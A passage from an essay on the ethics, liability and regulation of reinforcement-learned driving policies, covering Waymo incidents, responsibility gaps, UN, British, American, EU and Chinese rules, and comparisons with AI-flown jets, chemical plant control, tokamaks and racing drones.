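2. Pedestrians and cyclists have not consented to sharing the road with a learned policy.
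3. Therefore nobody may deploy a learned policy on public roads.

The second premise is true of most people, because using a street is not meaningful consent if the only alternative is to stay at home. But the first premise is too strong. Like the demands for full predictability and formal proof, it would forbid human driving, because giving every pedestrian a veto would stop nearly all traffic.

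We can reject the first premise without accepting every small risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a condition between letting anyone veto a risk and simply adding up harms and benefits. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic can meet this condition because people who face its dangers also use cars, buses, deliveries and ambulances. Traffic meets the condition less well for someone who lives beside a fast road and gets little benefit from it.

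Robotaxis could benefit even people who never ride in them by replacing human drivers who would have hit more pedestrians. Waymo's injury record makes this plausible on city streets. But Hansson's condition concerns each person exposed, so a fall in total injuries is not enough to meet it. A company would have to show that children, cyclists and people in poorer neighbourhoods also gain, or at least that they are not put at greater risk to make other people safer.

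Early trials are harder to justify because nobody yet knows whether the system is safer, and a company cannot get consent from everyone its cars pass, the way medical researchers ask their patients. It can only keep the added risk low and stop the trial when a serious fault appears. A trial also fits Hansson's condition better if the city that bears the risk later gets the safer service, and badly if the company sells the finished product only elsewhere.

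A public authority can decide whether to accept a risk on behalf of the people exposed to it, if it listens to them and has the power to refuse. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides during school drop-off and pick-up, after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Austin had to ask again. Atlanta's district told its bus drivers to take extra care when they saw a Waymo near a stop, so people endangered by the company's fault also had to do extra work because of it.

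Local people do not always agree about robotaxis. After the Santa Monica collision, the Teamsters union called for California to suspend Waymo's permit, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. The union also objects to robotaxis because they threaten its members' jobs. But a local parent who campaigns for safer streets said that more Waymos, along with better street design, would make children safer.

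The districts' requests still deserved a serious answer, because they covered only a few hours a day and followed a specific, recurring fault. Waymo would have needed evidence about driving near schools, not only a low injury rate across a whole city, to argue that the human drivers replacing its cars at those hours might endanger more children. Based on the available data, Koopman thinks Waymo's cars may be ten times worse than human drivers around stopped school buses, though he does not show the calculation.

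### The victim of a new kind of error

Suppose driverless cars cut a city's traffic deaths from 100 a year to 40. One of the 40 is a child killed by a car that passed her school bus because its software misread the situation. No competent human driver would have made that mistake. Her parents can truthfully say that she would probably have lived if the city had kept human drivers.

Defenders of the cars can answer the child's claim by pointing out that the cars had lowered her own risk too. The fact that 60 other people are alive because of the cars does not address her claim. If the city has a million residents and the deaths are spread evenly, each person's yearly risk fell from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Without knowing who would die, she and her parents had good reason to prefer the new cars. This makes any complaint about deployment itself fairly weak, even though her death is no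 less terrible.

The answer fails if her group's risk rose. Suppose 100,000 of the residents cycle, and cycling deaths rise from 20 to 30 while all other deaths fall from 80 to 10, so the total still falls from 100 to 40.

| Yearly risk of death per 100,000 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who cycle | 28 | 31 |
| Other residents | 8 | 1 |

The figures for cyclists include their share of the other deaths, which fall from 8 to 1 per 100,000, but cyclists are still worse off than before. They have a strong complaint even before anyone dies, because the city has made others safer partly by putting cyclists at greater risk. Hansson's condition would require the company to reduce that risk or stay off the roads where it arises.

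A victim can also have a complaint about how a company ran its service, even if everyone's risk fell. If the company knew that its cars passed stopped school buses, and could have kept the cars away from schools while it worked on a fix, the parents of a child killed by one of them can object that her death was easily avoidable. The company cannot answer this by pointing to lives saved elsewhere, because it could have saved those lives and removed this danger too.

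The girl in Santa Monica could make a similar complaint, although she was not badly hurt. If Waymo's model is right, a human driver approaching at the same speed would have hit her harder, so she has little reason to object that a computer was driving. But she can still object that the car was doing 17 mph past a queue of parents dropping off their children, when it could have gone slower while inconveniencing almost no one.

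## Responsibility for harm and the conditions set by law

The girl in Santa Monica could complain about a speed that no person chose at the time. Someone should answer her, but "responsible" has several meanings. A responsible person may deserve blame or punishment, owe the victim money, or have a duty to prevent a repeat. A person can have one of these responsibilities without the others, as when parents who did nothing wrong pay for a window their child broke.

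### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Applied to driving, their reasoning is:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over the act that caused it and could have foreseen it.
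2. Nobody has enough control over a learned policy's act, or enough foresight of it.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm.

Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone. He thinks it unfair to blame either human for a choice the machine made for itself, and pointless to punish a machine. Since someone must be able to answer for a killing in war, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. That last step is weaker for road traffic. We allow people to drive even though some road deaths are nobody's fault, as when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel and hits someone.

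The first premise is false if it requires control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver who falls asleep has no control when the car hits someone, but is still responsible because he could have decided not to drive. Responsibility also does not require foresight of the particular victim. A fireworks maker who knows that one rocket in 10,000 explodes too early is responsible for the injuries, even though nobody could have known who would be hurt.

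A robotaxi company is in a similar position. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week and are in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so the company can expect about 140 injury crashes a year. Other drivers will cause many of these, but Waymo can expect its software to contribute to some. Whenever it sends out the fleet, it accepts that risk on other people's behalf.

This makes the company answerable, but it doesn't show that anyone there deserves blame. If the rate is low and the company took every reasonable precaution, a particular injury may be nobody's fault. Defenders of the gap can reply that this is what troubles them, because a human who drives past a stopped school bus is usually to blame, but nobody may be to blame when a machine does the same thing.

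That depends on the second premise, which is more plausible for some policies than for others. Matthias was concerned with machines that keep learning in use, so their makers' influence fades as they adapt. A frozen policy doesn't learn in use, and its maker chose its reward, its training data, its tests and the roads on which it may drive. The maker can also take all its cars off a road within a day. It can't steer during the split second before a crash, but it has more control over its cars than a parent has over a 17-year-old who has borrowed the family car.

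A company can also foresee more failures as it gains experience with its cars. When a Waymo car first passed a stopped school bus after the software release of August 2025, the company's engineers may not have foreseen the fault, and the main question would have been whether they had tested the release properly. By the time a school district had documented many such violations, Waymo knew what its cars might do. Any gap in responsibility therefore closes once the company knows of a failure and can restrict its cars.

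Reinforcement learning gives the maker another kind of responsibility. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser call reinforcement learning outcome-based, because programmers specify a reward and accept whatever behaviour earns it. They call imitation learning behaviour-based, and compare the difference to managing people by results or by rules of conduct. An employer who pays couriers by the delivery and ignores their driving shares the blame when they speed, even if nobody told them to. Similarly, a company whose reward encourages hasty driving can't excuse itself by saying the policy found the behaviour on its own.

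Responsibility can also be hard to assign inside organisations. Reward designers, sensor suppliers, test managers and remote assistants may each contribute a little to a crash that none of them could have foreseen alone. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it would arise with hand-written software too.

Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, as regulators already do with tyres and lamps. A GlobalAutoRegs summary lists possible drawbacks, including suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. A law can make responsibility clear by naming one company that must answer for the driving.

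### Paying without being at fault

Courts have long made people pay, without proof of fault, for harm caused by activities such as using explosives or keeping dangerous animals. A state can likewise make a company pay for every injury its driverless cars cause. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggested that users could share the cost instead, through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all take part in the same risky practice.

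Either scheme would compensate victims without settling who was to blame. The parents of a dead child may want to know whether someone ignored a warning, and they won't learn that from a payment, especially if the settlement keeps the company's records secret. John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people will look for a culprit even when nobody deserves punishment. They may pick a scapegoat, such as the safety driver.

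It is better to look for blame in the decisions people made before the crash and the information they had at the time. Sometimes no one will be to blame. In other cases an executive may have ignored reports or hidden evidence, and criminal law can deal with that without treating the network as a criminal. In *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, Gless and Ligeti (2023) criticise EU lawmakers for concentrating on technical standards and propose rules for criminal liability as well.

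### A duty of care for the automated driver

Someone hurt by a human driver usually has to show that the driver was careless, but someone hurt by a driverless car may have to sue over a defective product, which can be much harder. In many American states, a person who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or prevented the harm.

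For a learned policy, the alternative might be a different reward, more training examples or a stricter runtime check. The victim's experts would need the software, the training data and a simulator to test it. The company could still answer that the change would have caused other crashes, and this can be a serious answer. In Guan and Li's experiment, ordinary retraining caused far more failures than it fixed. If the experts cost $300,000 and the damages would be $50,000, few lawyers would take the case.

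American courts can sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, so the victim doesn't always have to find the fault inside the network. But a company can argue that a single bad decision doesn't prove a bad design, especially if its fleet crashes less often than human drivers.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman propose a simpler test in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). A court would treat the computer as the driver and compare the car's behaviour in each crash with what an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable human driver would have done. If the human driver would have avoided the harm, the manufacturer would be liable for the computer's negligence. The test does not require anyone to explain why the network acted as it did.

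Passing a stopped school bus and hitting a child would clearly fail this test. The Santa Monica collision is less clear. The car's reaction would probably pass, but the duty of care also covers how the car approached, and a reasonable driver might have gone more slowly.

American judges sometimes express the duty of care as a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

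B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph past the school would have cost about eight seconds. If an hour of the taxi's time is worth $20, B is about 4.4 cents. If injuring a child counts as a loss of $1 million, driving at 17 mph is negligent when slowing down would prevent more than one such injury in about 22 million passes. The dollar values are invented, and many people would object to pricing a child's injury at all. But even with a much lower price, the case for slowing down outside a school at drop-off time would be strong.

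One advantage of the proposal is that a good average doesn't excuse a careless act. A human driver with 30 years of safe driving still has to pay for running a red light. Defenders of the technology have little reason to fear that this penalises systems that are safer overall but make unusual mistakes. Suppose human drivers in a city carelessly injure 100 people a year, and the robotaxis that replace them injure 18, including 12 whom a careful human driver would not have injured. The company would pay for those 12 injuries, while the drivers' insurers would have paid for all 100.

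A more serious weakness is that a human standard may be too low for a machine. If a car's lidar detects a pedestrian on an unlit road at 80 metres, and a human would have seen her only at 30, a car that ignores the lidar until 30 metres drives no worse than a reasonable person but is still badly designed. The human standard is also of little use when a whole fleet stops in the road during a power cut, because no single driver could do that. Victims should therefore be able to rely on the duty of care in ordinary crashes without losing the right to sue over a defect.

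Other legal systems have found different ways to spare the victim an inquiry into the network:

| Law or proposal | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|
| Design-defect law in many American states | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced or prevented the harm |
| Widen and Koopman's duty of care | A reasonable human driver would have avoided the harm |
| Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | An insured automated car caused the accident while driving itself |
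| The EU's revised Product Liability Directive | The product was defective, but a court may presume this in some cases |

The British rule is the simplest for someone hit by a car, because the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The technical dispute is then between two companies that can afford it. The EU directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A court can order the company being sued to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. The court may also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

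### The UN rules of June 2026

Liability law applies after an injury, and a company with enough money can treat damages as a business expense. Governments therefore also set conditions that a system must meet before it drives. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving.

The UN adopted two texts on automated driving systems because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 treaty, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of the 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that negotiators developed the two in parallel to harmonise the technical requirements.

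The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month. The global regulation needs a further step in each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that treaty members are expected to start adopting all or part of it, but that a country can decline by explaining its reasons in writing.

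The basic standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is hard to measure, and stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard. A manufacturer may compare its system with a model of a human driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or combine the two. The guidance treats no approach as better than the others.

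That freedom could decide borderline cases. In Santa Monica, Waymo does well against a model of human reactions but may not against a list of behaviours that includes anticipating hidden children. If the company can choose the comparison after seeing the results, it will tend to choose the one it passes. An approval authority should therefore require the company to commit to a method before the tests.

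The rules also require:

- **A safety case**, which sets out claims about the system's safety, arguments for them and supporting evidence.
- **An audited safety management system**, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the system's life.
- **Credible tests** in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads.
- **Monitoring in use**, including prompt notice of critical events and regular reports on wider trends.
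- **Data recording**, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. This approach suits learned policies, because a company could train its policy to pass any fixed list of tests without making it safe in other situations.

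A drawback of relying on a safety case is that much depends on who reviews it. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warns in its comments to NHTSA that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority reviews the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. A country that lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles could adopt the same technical text without this review.

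Even an authority that wants to be strict may find gaps in the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 Britain listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Governments plan at least two rounds of amendments, with the final proposals due by January 2029.

### What the UN rules do about artificial intelligence

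The UN rules are technology-neutral, so a system has to meet the same safety standard whether its engineers wrote its driving rules by hand or trained a neural network (Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation*; University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026).

Governments regard the matter as unsettled. According to a 2025 proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical tasks. An auditor may know how to check a brake but not how to judge whether a billion simulated miles were realistic. The group's first product, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies risks such as poor documentation and weak governance and gives examples of how to manage them,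 but sets no new requirements.

In October 2026, Japan proposed considering special requirements for end-to-end systems, which use one AI model for the whole driving task. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include limited insight into the systems' decisions, trouble reproducing them, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. Japan wants governments to agree on the problems before amending the rules. These concerns are not specific to reinforcement learning, since they apply equally to a large network that learned entirely from human drivers.

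In the same month, the Netherlands suggested that companies instead have an audited management system for AI, covering their data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and renewed approval of model updates.

The Dutch proposal would help companies correct faults quickly, but it relies heavily on their procedures. Waymo says it reviews every major release, yet its August 2025 release caused cars to pass stopped school buses. A good process makes such mistakes less likely but can't guarantee that a particular model is safe. Existing UN rules on software updates instead require a manufacturer to assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval and, if it does, to return to the approval authority. That works for a frozen policy with numbered releases, but not for one that keeps learning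 on the road.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle has a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is immune from prosecution for most driving offences. A licensed operator oversees journeys without such a person. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to falsify or withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Investigators can prove these offences without understanding the neural network that drives the car.

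The government aims to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027, and in June 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles that will guide authorisation. A vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes holding vehicles to the standard of careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one.

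Britain's Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier consulted on whether automated cars should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general. The government now argues that a standard higher than "careful and competent" has no agreed definition, would go beyond the UN rules, and could delay a technology that is likely to save lives.

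It also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Authorities would instead look for good behaviour, including controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and interacting safely with other road users. The Department for Transport expects that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers.

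That inference is the weakest part of the British plan, because a learned policy may have gaps that a learner driver would not have. Evidence from observed behaviour therefore needs to be supplemented with large-scale simulation and searches for unusual failures.

Three of the ten draft principles are relevant to problems with learned policies. Cars should behave in ways that other road users understand. They should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would rule out protecting passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk. Any comparison with human drivers should use data representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This last principle is fair but difficult to follow without mileage data for such drivers. Companies will probably have to compare their cars with a model of a good driver, whose assumptions will need as much scrutiny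 as the cars.

The draft has no principle on explainability, which the Department for Transport would rather cover elsewhere in the regulations. That is reasonable if the later rules give investigators the recordings and software version they need to replay a crash.

### The United States

Federal law does not require automated systems to pass a driving test. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, most of which concern equipment. NHTSA usually gets involved later, when it investigates defects and oversees recalls. The agency is now adapting some equipment standards to cars without manual controls. One proposal would exempt these cars from the pointless requirement to display the selected gear, but it would not establish whether they can drive.

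The main federal work on driving ability is voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began collecting comments on new guidance, and it will accept them for a year. The guidance may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and driverless deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, but NHTSA has asked to renew this requirement in a form that is less burdensome for them. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include miles driven and any use of remote assistance, since crash counts mean little without the distance driven. In one of its surveys, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones.

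American regulators can therefore act forcefully against a known fault, as Waymo's recalls show, but federal law lets a company put a new driving policy on the road without first convincing anyone outside the company that it drives safely. States fill part of this gap. California requires permits for testing and for driverless service, and the state gained two useful powers in 2026.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice serves mainly as evidence for the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the permits. Repeated notices for the same manoeuvre would reveal a fault in the fleet's software, whereas tickets given to different human drivers may be unrelated.

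The second lets the department restrict a company's fleet size, roads, speeds or weather conditions without suspending its whole permit. A regulator that can only suspend whole permits may hesitate to act on a limited fault, or may remove cars from streets where they prevent injuries. The November order that kept Waymo off freeways but not city streets shows how a narrower restriction can work.

### China and the European Union

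China's representative told UN colleagues in January 2026 that the national regulation China is writing builds on the draft global one and adds more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). More detail makes compliance easier to check, but it may also encourage companies to train for the listed tests.

The city of Shenzhen adopted an influential local liability rule in 2022. If a fully driverless car is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager pays the victim and can then seek the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. As in Britain, the victim does not have to find the fault in the software.

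The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex to approve through tests alone, so manufacturers must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. The Dutch approval of Tesla's system followed a different route because that system still relies on a human driver.

### Should learned policies have their own rules?

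These laws mostly treat a learned policy like any other driving software. Even the EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval law. The clearest exception is the revised Product Liability Directive, which requires courts deciding whether a product was defective to consider its ability to keep learning after release.

There are good reasons to hold learned and hand-written software to the same safety standard. A pedestrian's injury is no less serious if an engineer wrote the faulty rule by hand, and the software faults in the Uber crash in Tempe involved settings that engineers had chosen. Most vehicles also combine hand-written and learned parts. If the law were stricter about learned parts, companies would have an incentive to relabel their software or keep a worse hand-written component. If it were more lenient, they could escape responsibility by training a behaviour that they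 would not risk writing by hand.

A common standard can still require different evidence for different systems. An engineer who changes one written rule can often work out which situations the change affects. Retraining a network can alter its behaviour anywhere, so after each update a company should have to run the full range of safety tests, including some it has never seen. It should also keep every released version and the simulator needed to replay that version's decisions, which would address part of Japan's concern about reproducibility. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, regulators should also require companies to report the reward's break-even distance per crash.

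A policy that keeps learning on public roads should be considered separately, because the evidence in its safety case is about an earlier version. A responsibility gap is also most plausible for this kind of policy. A company could close the gap by accepting liability however the policy changes, but this would compensate people harmed by untested changes without preventing the harm. For now, regulators have good reason to require that policies stop learning before release.

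For frozen policies, regulators could combine the speed of the Dutch proposal with the caution of renewed approval. A company could immediately slow its cars or take them off certain roads and report the change afterwards, as long as the restriction doesn't leave cars stranded in traffic. An update that lets cars drive faster, enter new roads or resume a manoeuvre that had gone wrong would need an outside review first.

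## Aircraft, chemical plants and other settings

If a regulator keeps robotaxis off a road, human drivers can still use it, and a car in trouble can usually stop. Other machines may have neither option, while some have safeguards that no street could have. Five features of a setting could change the answer reached for roads:

- whether a mistake can hurt people who never agreed to the risk
- whether the machine has a safe state to fall back on, such as standing still
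- how much time a person or an automatic check has to correct a mistake
- how accurately a simulator reproduces the machine and its surroundings
- how often failures occur where engineers can observe and count them

### A fighter jet with safety pilots aboard

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. In December 2022, AI agents began flying it in a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. In September 2023, the agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

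At 1,200 mph, a jet covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. If the two jets were closing at that speed, a safety pilot who reacted only after a wrong turn at that distance could hardly have prevented a collision. A safety pilot is useful only if the test leaves room to recover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the X-62A's test system provides this room by confining experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle.

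An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that ends in steady flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a runtime check that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn with radius

R = V² / (g tan φ)

Here V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn radius is about 2.4 km. A jet heading straight for the edge of its permitted airspace must therefore begin its turn at least that far away.

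The check passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, though the jet briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g. But a human was flying the jet in these tests. The closest evidence for a learned policy is a simulation in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), in which a similar check kept an X-62A within its limits while a network trained by reinforcement learning flew it. The Air Force says only that the agents in the real dogfights used machine learning, so it is unclear how much of their skill came from reinforcement learning.

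The programme also shows why winning is a poor measure of safety. AI agents beat human pilots in all five earlier simulated dogfights, but Defense News (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Officials would not say how often the AI won in the air. Even if no safety pilot took over in any of the 21 test flights up to September 2023, the true rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as one in seven flights.

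Testing has since moved to harder tasks. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes agents that practised evading missiles in billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points on the X-62A. In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The target was a real aircraft, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that a safety pilot is still on board for all such tests. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also tested stricter rules for keeping an agent within set limits.

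In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's James Valpiani said many hard questions remain about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

A wrong action in these tests could destroy a jet and kill its crew or the pilot of the other aircraft. These people are professionals who know about the experiment, so the risk is much easier to justify than a similar risk to pedestrians. The military also wants uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Those aircraft would put no crew of their own in danger, but they would have no safety pilot, so the record from crewed tests could not be assumed to apply to them.

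### Two valves in a chemical plant

A plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It belonged to the chemical company JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but on one column operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level stable and use as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the control-system maker Yokogawa, describes how the two companies handed over this task:

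1. They built a simulator from plant data and trained a policy in it by reinforcement learning.
2. Engineers compared the policy's choices with plant data and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. The policy then controlled the valves directly, within written limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block dangerous operations, stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off.

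In January and February 2022, the policy ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. The plant kept its emergency shutdown system and prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption after almost a year of operation, in which the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. The policy had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and it stayed in use after engineers modified the plant. By 2026, it had run for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems caused by the model.

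Four years on one column is a short record for judging rare accidents. By the rule used earlier for road deaths, four years without a serious fault are compatible with a true rate of one every 16 months. The plant's safety therefore has to depend on the interlocks and the shutdown system rather than on the policy's record. Those systems should work whatever the policy does to the valves.

A poor valve setting would normally waste some of the company's steam or make some of its product substandard, and operators would have minutes to correct it. But butadiene is highly flammable, and in the worst case a large leak could kill workers, and perhaps neighbours who never agreed to the experiment and gain little from the saved steam.

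The method has spread to larger plants. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that several reinforcement-learning agents now control the removal of acid gases from natural gas at a plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. Hydrocarbon Engineering describes a similar sequence of simulation, evaluation and connection to the plant's existing safety functions. All these figures come from companies with an interest in the technology.

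On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with built-in AI functions, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). This makes AI control easier to adopt, but a customer who skips the six months of human review can't rely on the Yokkaichi results.

### Plasma that escapes in milliseconds

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Its controller constantly adjusts the currents in the magnetic coils. In many designs, including the simulated British-style tokamak in *Praxist* (2026), the plasma moves uncontrollably up or down if the controller stops correcting it. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025).

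If the plasma is one millimetre out of place and this error doubles every five milliseconds, it reaches 128 millimetres after 35 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to react to a signal, so a human is too slow to supervise the controller or replace it. A learned policy therefore has to compete with conventional automatic control.

Researchers first showed in 2022 that a reinforcement-learning policy could control a real tokamak's coils. The 2025 paper applies the idea to DIII-D, an American tokamak. Its policy trains in a physics simulator and works from magnetic measurements without first reconstructing the plasma's shape. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a 2026 demonstration of this approach on DIII-D, along with reinforcement-learning research for several tokamaks in China and South Korea. *Reinforcement learning for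 vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) applies the method to controlling the plasma's vertical position, where there is least time to correct a mistake.

If the policy loses control of the plasma in a tokamak, the plasma can hit the wall and damage the machine. The laboratory pays for the repairs and loses experimental time. People outside face almost no danger from the loss of control itself, because the fusion reaction stops when the plasma cools. Tokamaks also run in short pulses, so researchers can study a failure before they try again.

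Only another automatic system could intervene in time. *Praxist* compares its results with a controller modelled on the one used at MAST-U, a British tokamak, where a simple, separate feedback loop stabilises the plasma's vertical position while slower software adjusts its shape. A laboratory could keep that loop and let a learned policy control only the shape. If the policy also controls the vertical position, a backup has only milliseconds to detect and correct an error, and will sometimes be too late.

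### Drones against human champions

In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots at a race in Abu Dhabi. UAS Vision's *AI Drone Beats Human Champions at Abu Dhabi Racing Event* calls this a first for an international drone-racing competition. The drone had one camera and a motion sensor. The team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that commanded the motors directly, and the drone flew at nearly 100 km/h, according to DroneXL (2026).

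A human won the next contest, in January 2026. The team TII Racing had set the championship's fastest lap, 12.032 seconds (tbreak, *Man vs Machine*), but the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat its drone in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover (DRONELIFE, 2026). These reports do not say how TII Racing trained its drone, so the crash is not evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, but it does show that a very fast system can be less dependable than a person.

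Nobody can correct a racing drone in time, because at 100 km/h it flies about seven metres in a quarter of a second. Cutting the power doesn't stop it immediately either, since a drone two metres up could still travel up to 18 metres before it landed. A net between the course and the spectators protects them without having to detect anything, so a wrong action loses the team only a drone and perhaps a race.

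In drone racing, the safety net between the drone and people matters more than the policy's skill. *On Your Own* (2026) reports that an autonomous drone matched professional pilots even in a hall without external tracking equipment. That result wouldn't justify flying the same policy at racing speed down a street full of people.

### How the settings compare with roads

| | City robotaxi | X-62A tests | Distillation column | Tokamak | Racing drone |
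|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost of a bad error | death or injury | loss of a jet and its crew | spoiled product; at worst, a fire | damaged machine | broken drone |
| Who bears it | passengers and bystanders | aircrew | company; at worst, workers and neighbours | laboratory | racing team |
| Time to correct it | often under a second | about a second at closest range | minutes, for ordinary errors | milliseconds | a fraction of a second |
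| What can intervene | runtime check | safety pilot, runtime check | operators, interlocks, shutdown | another automatic controller | net |
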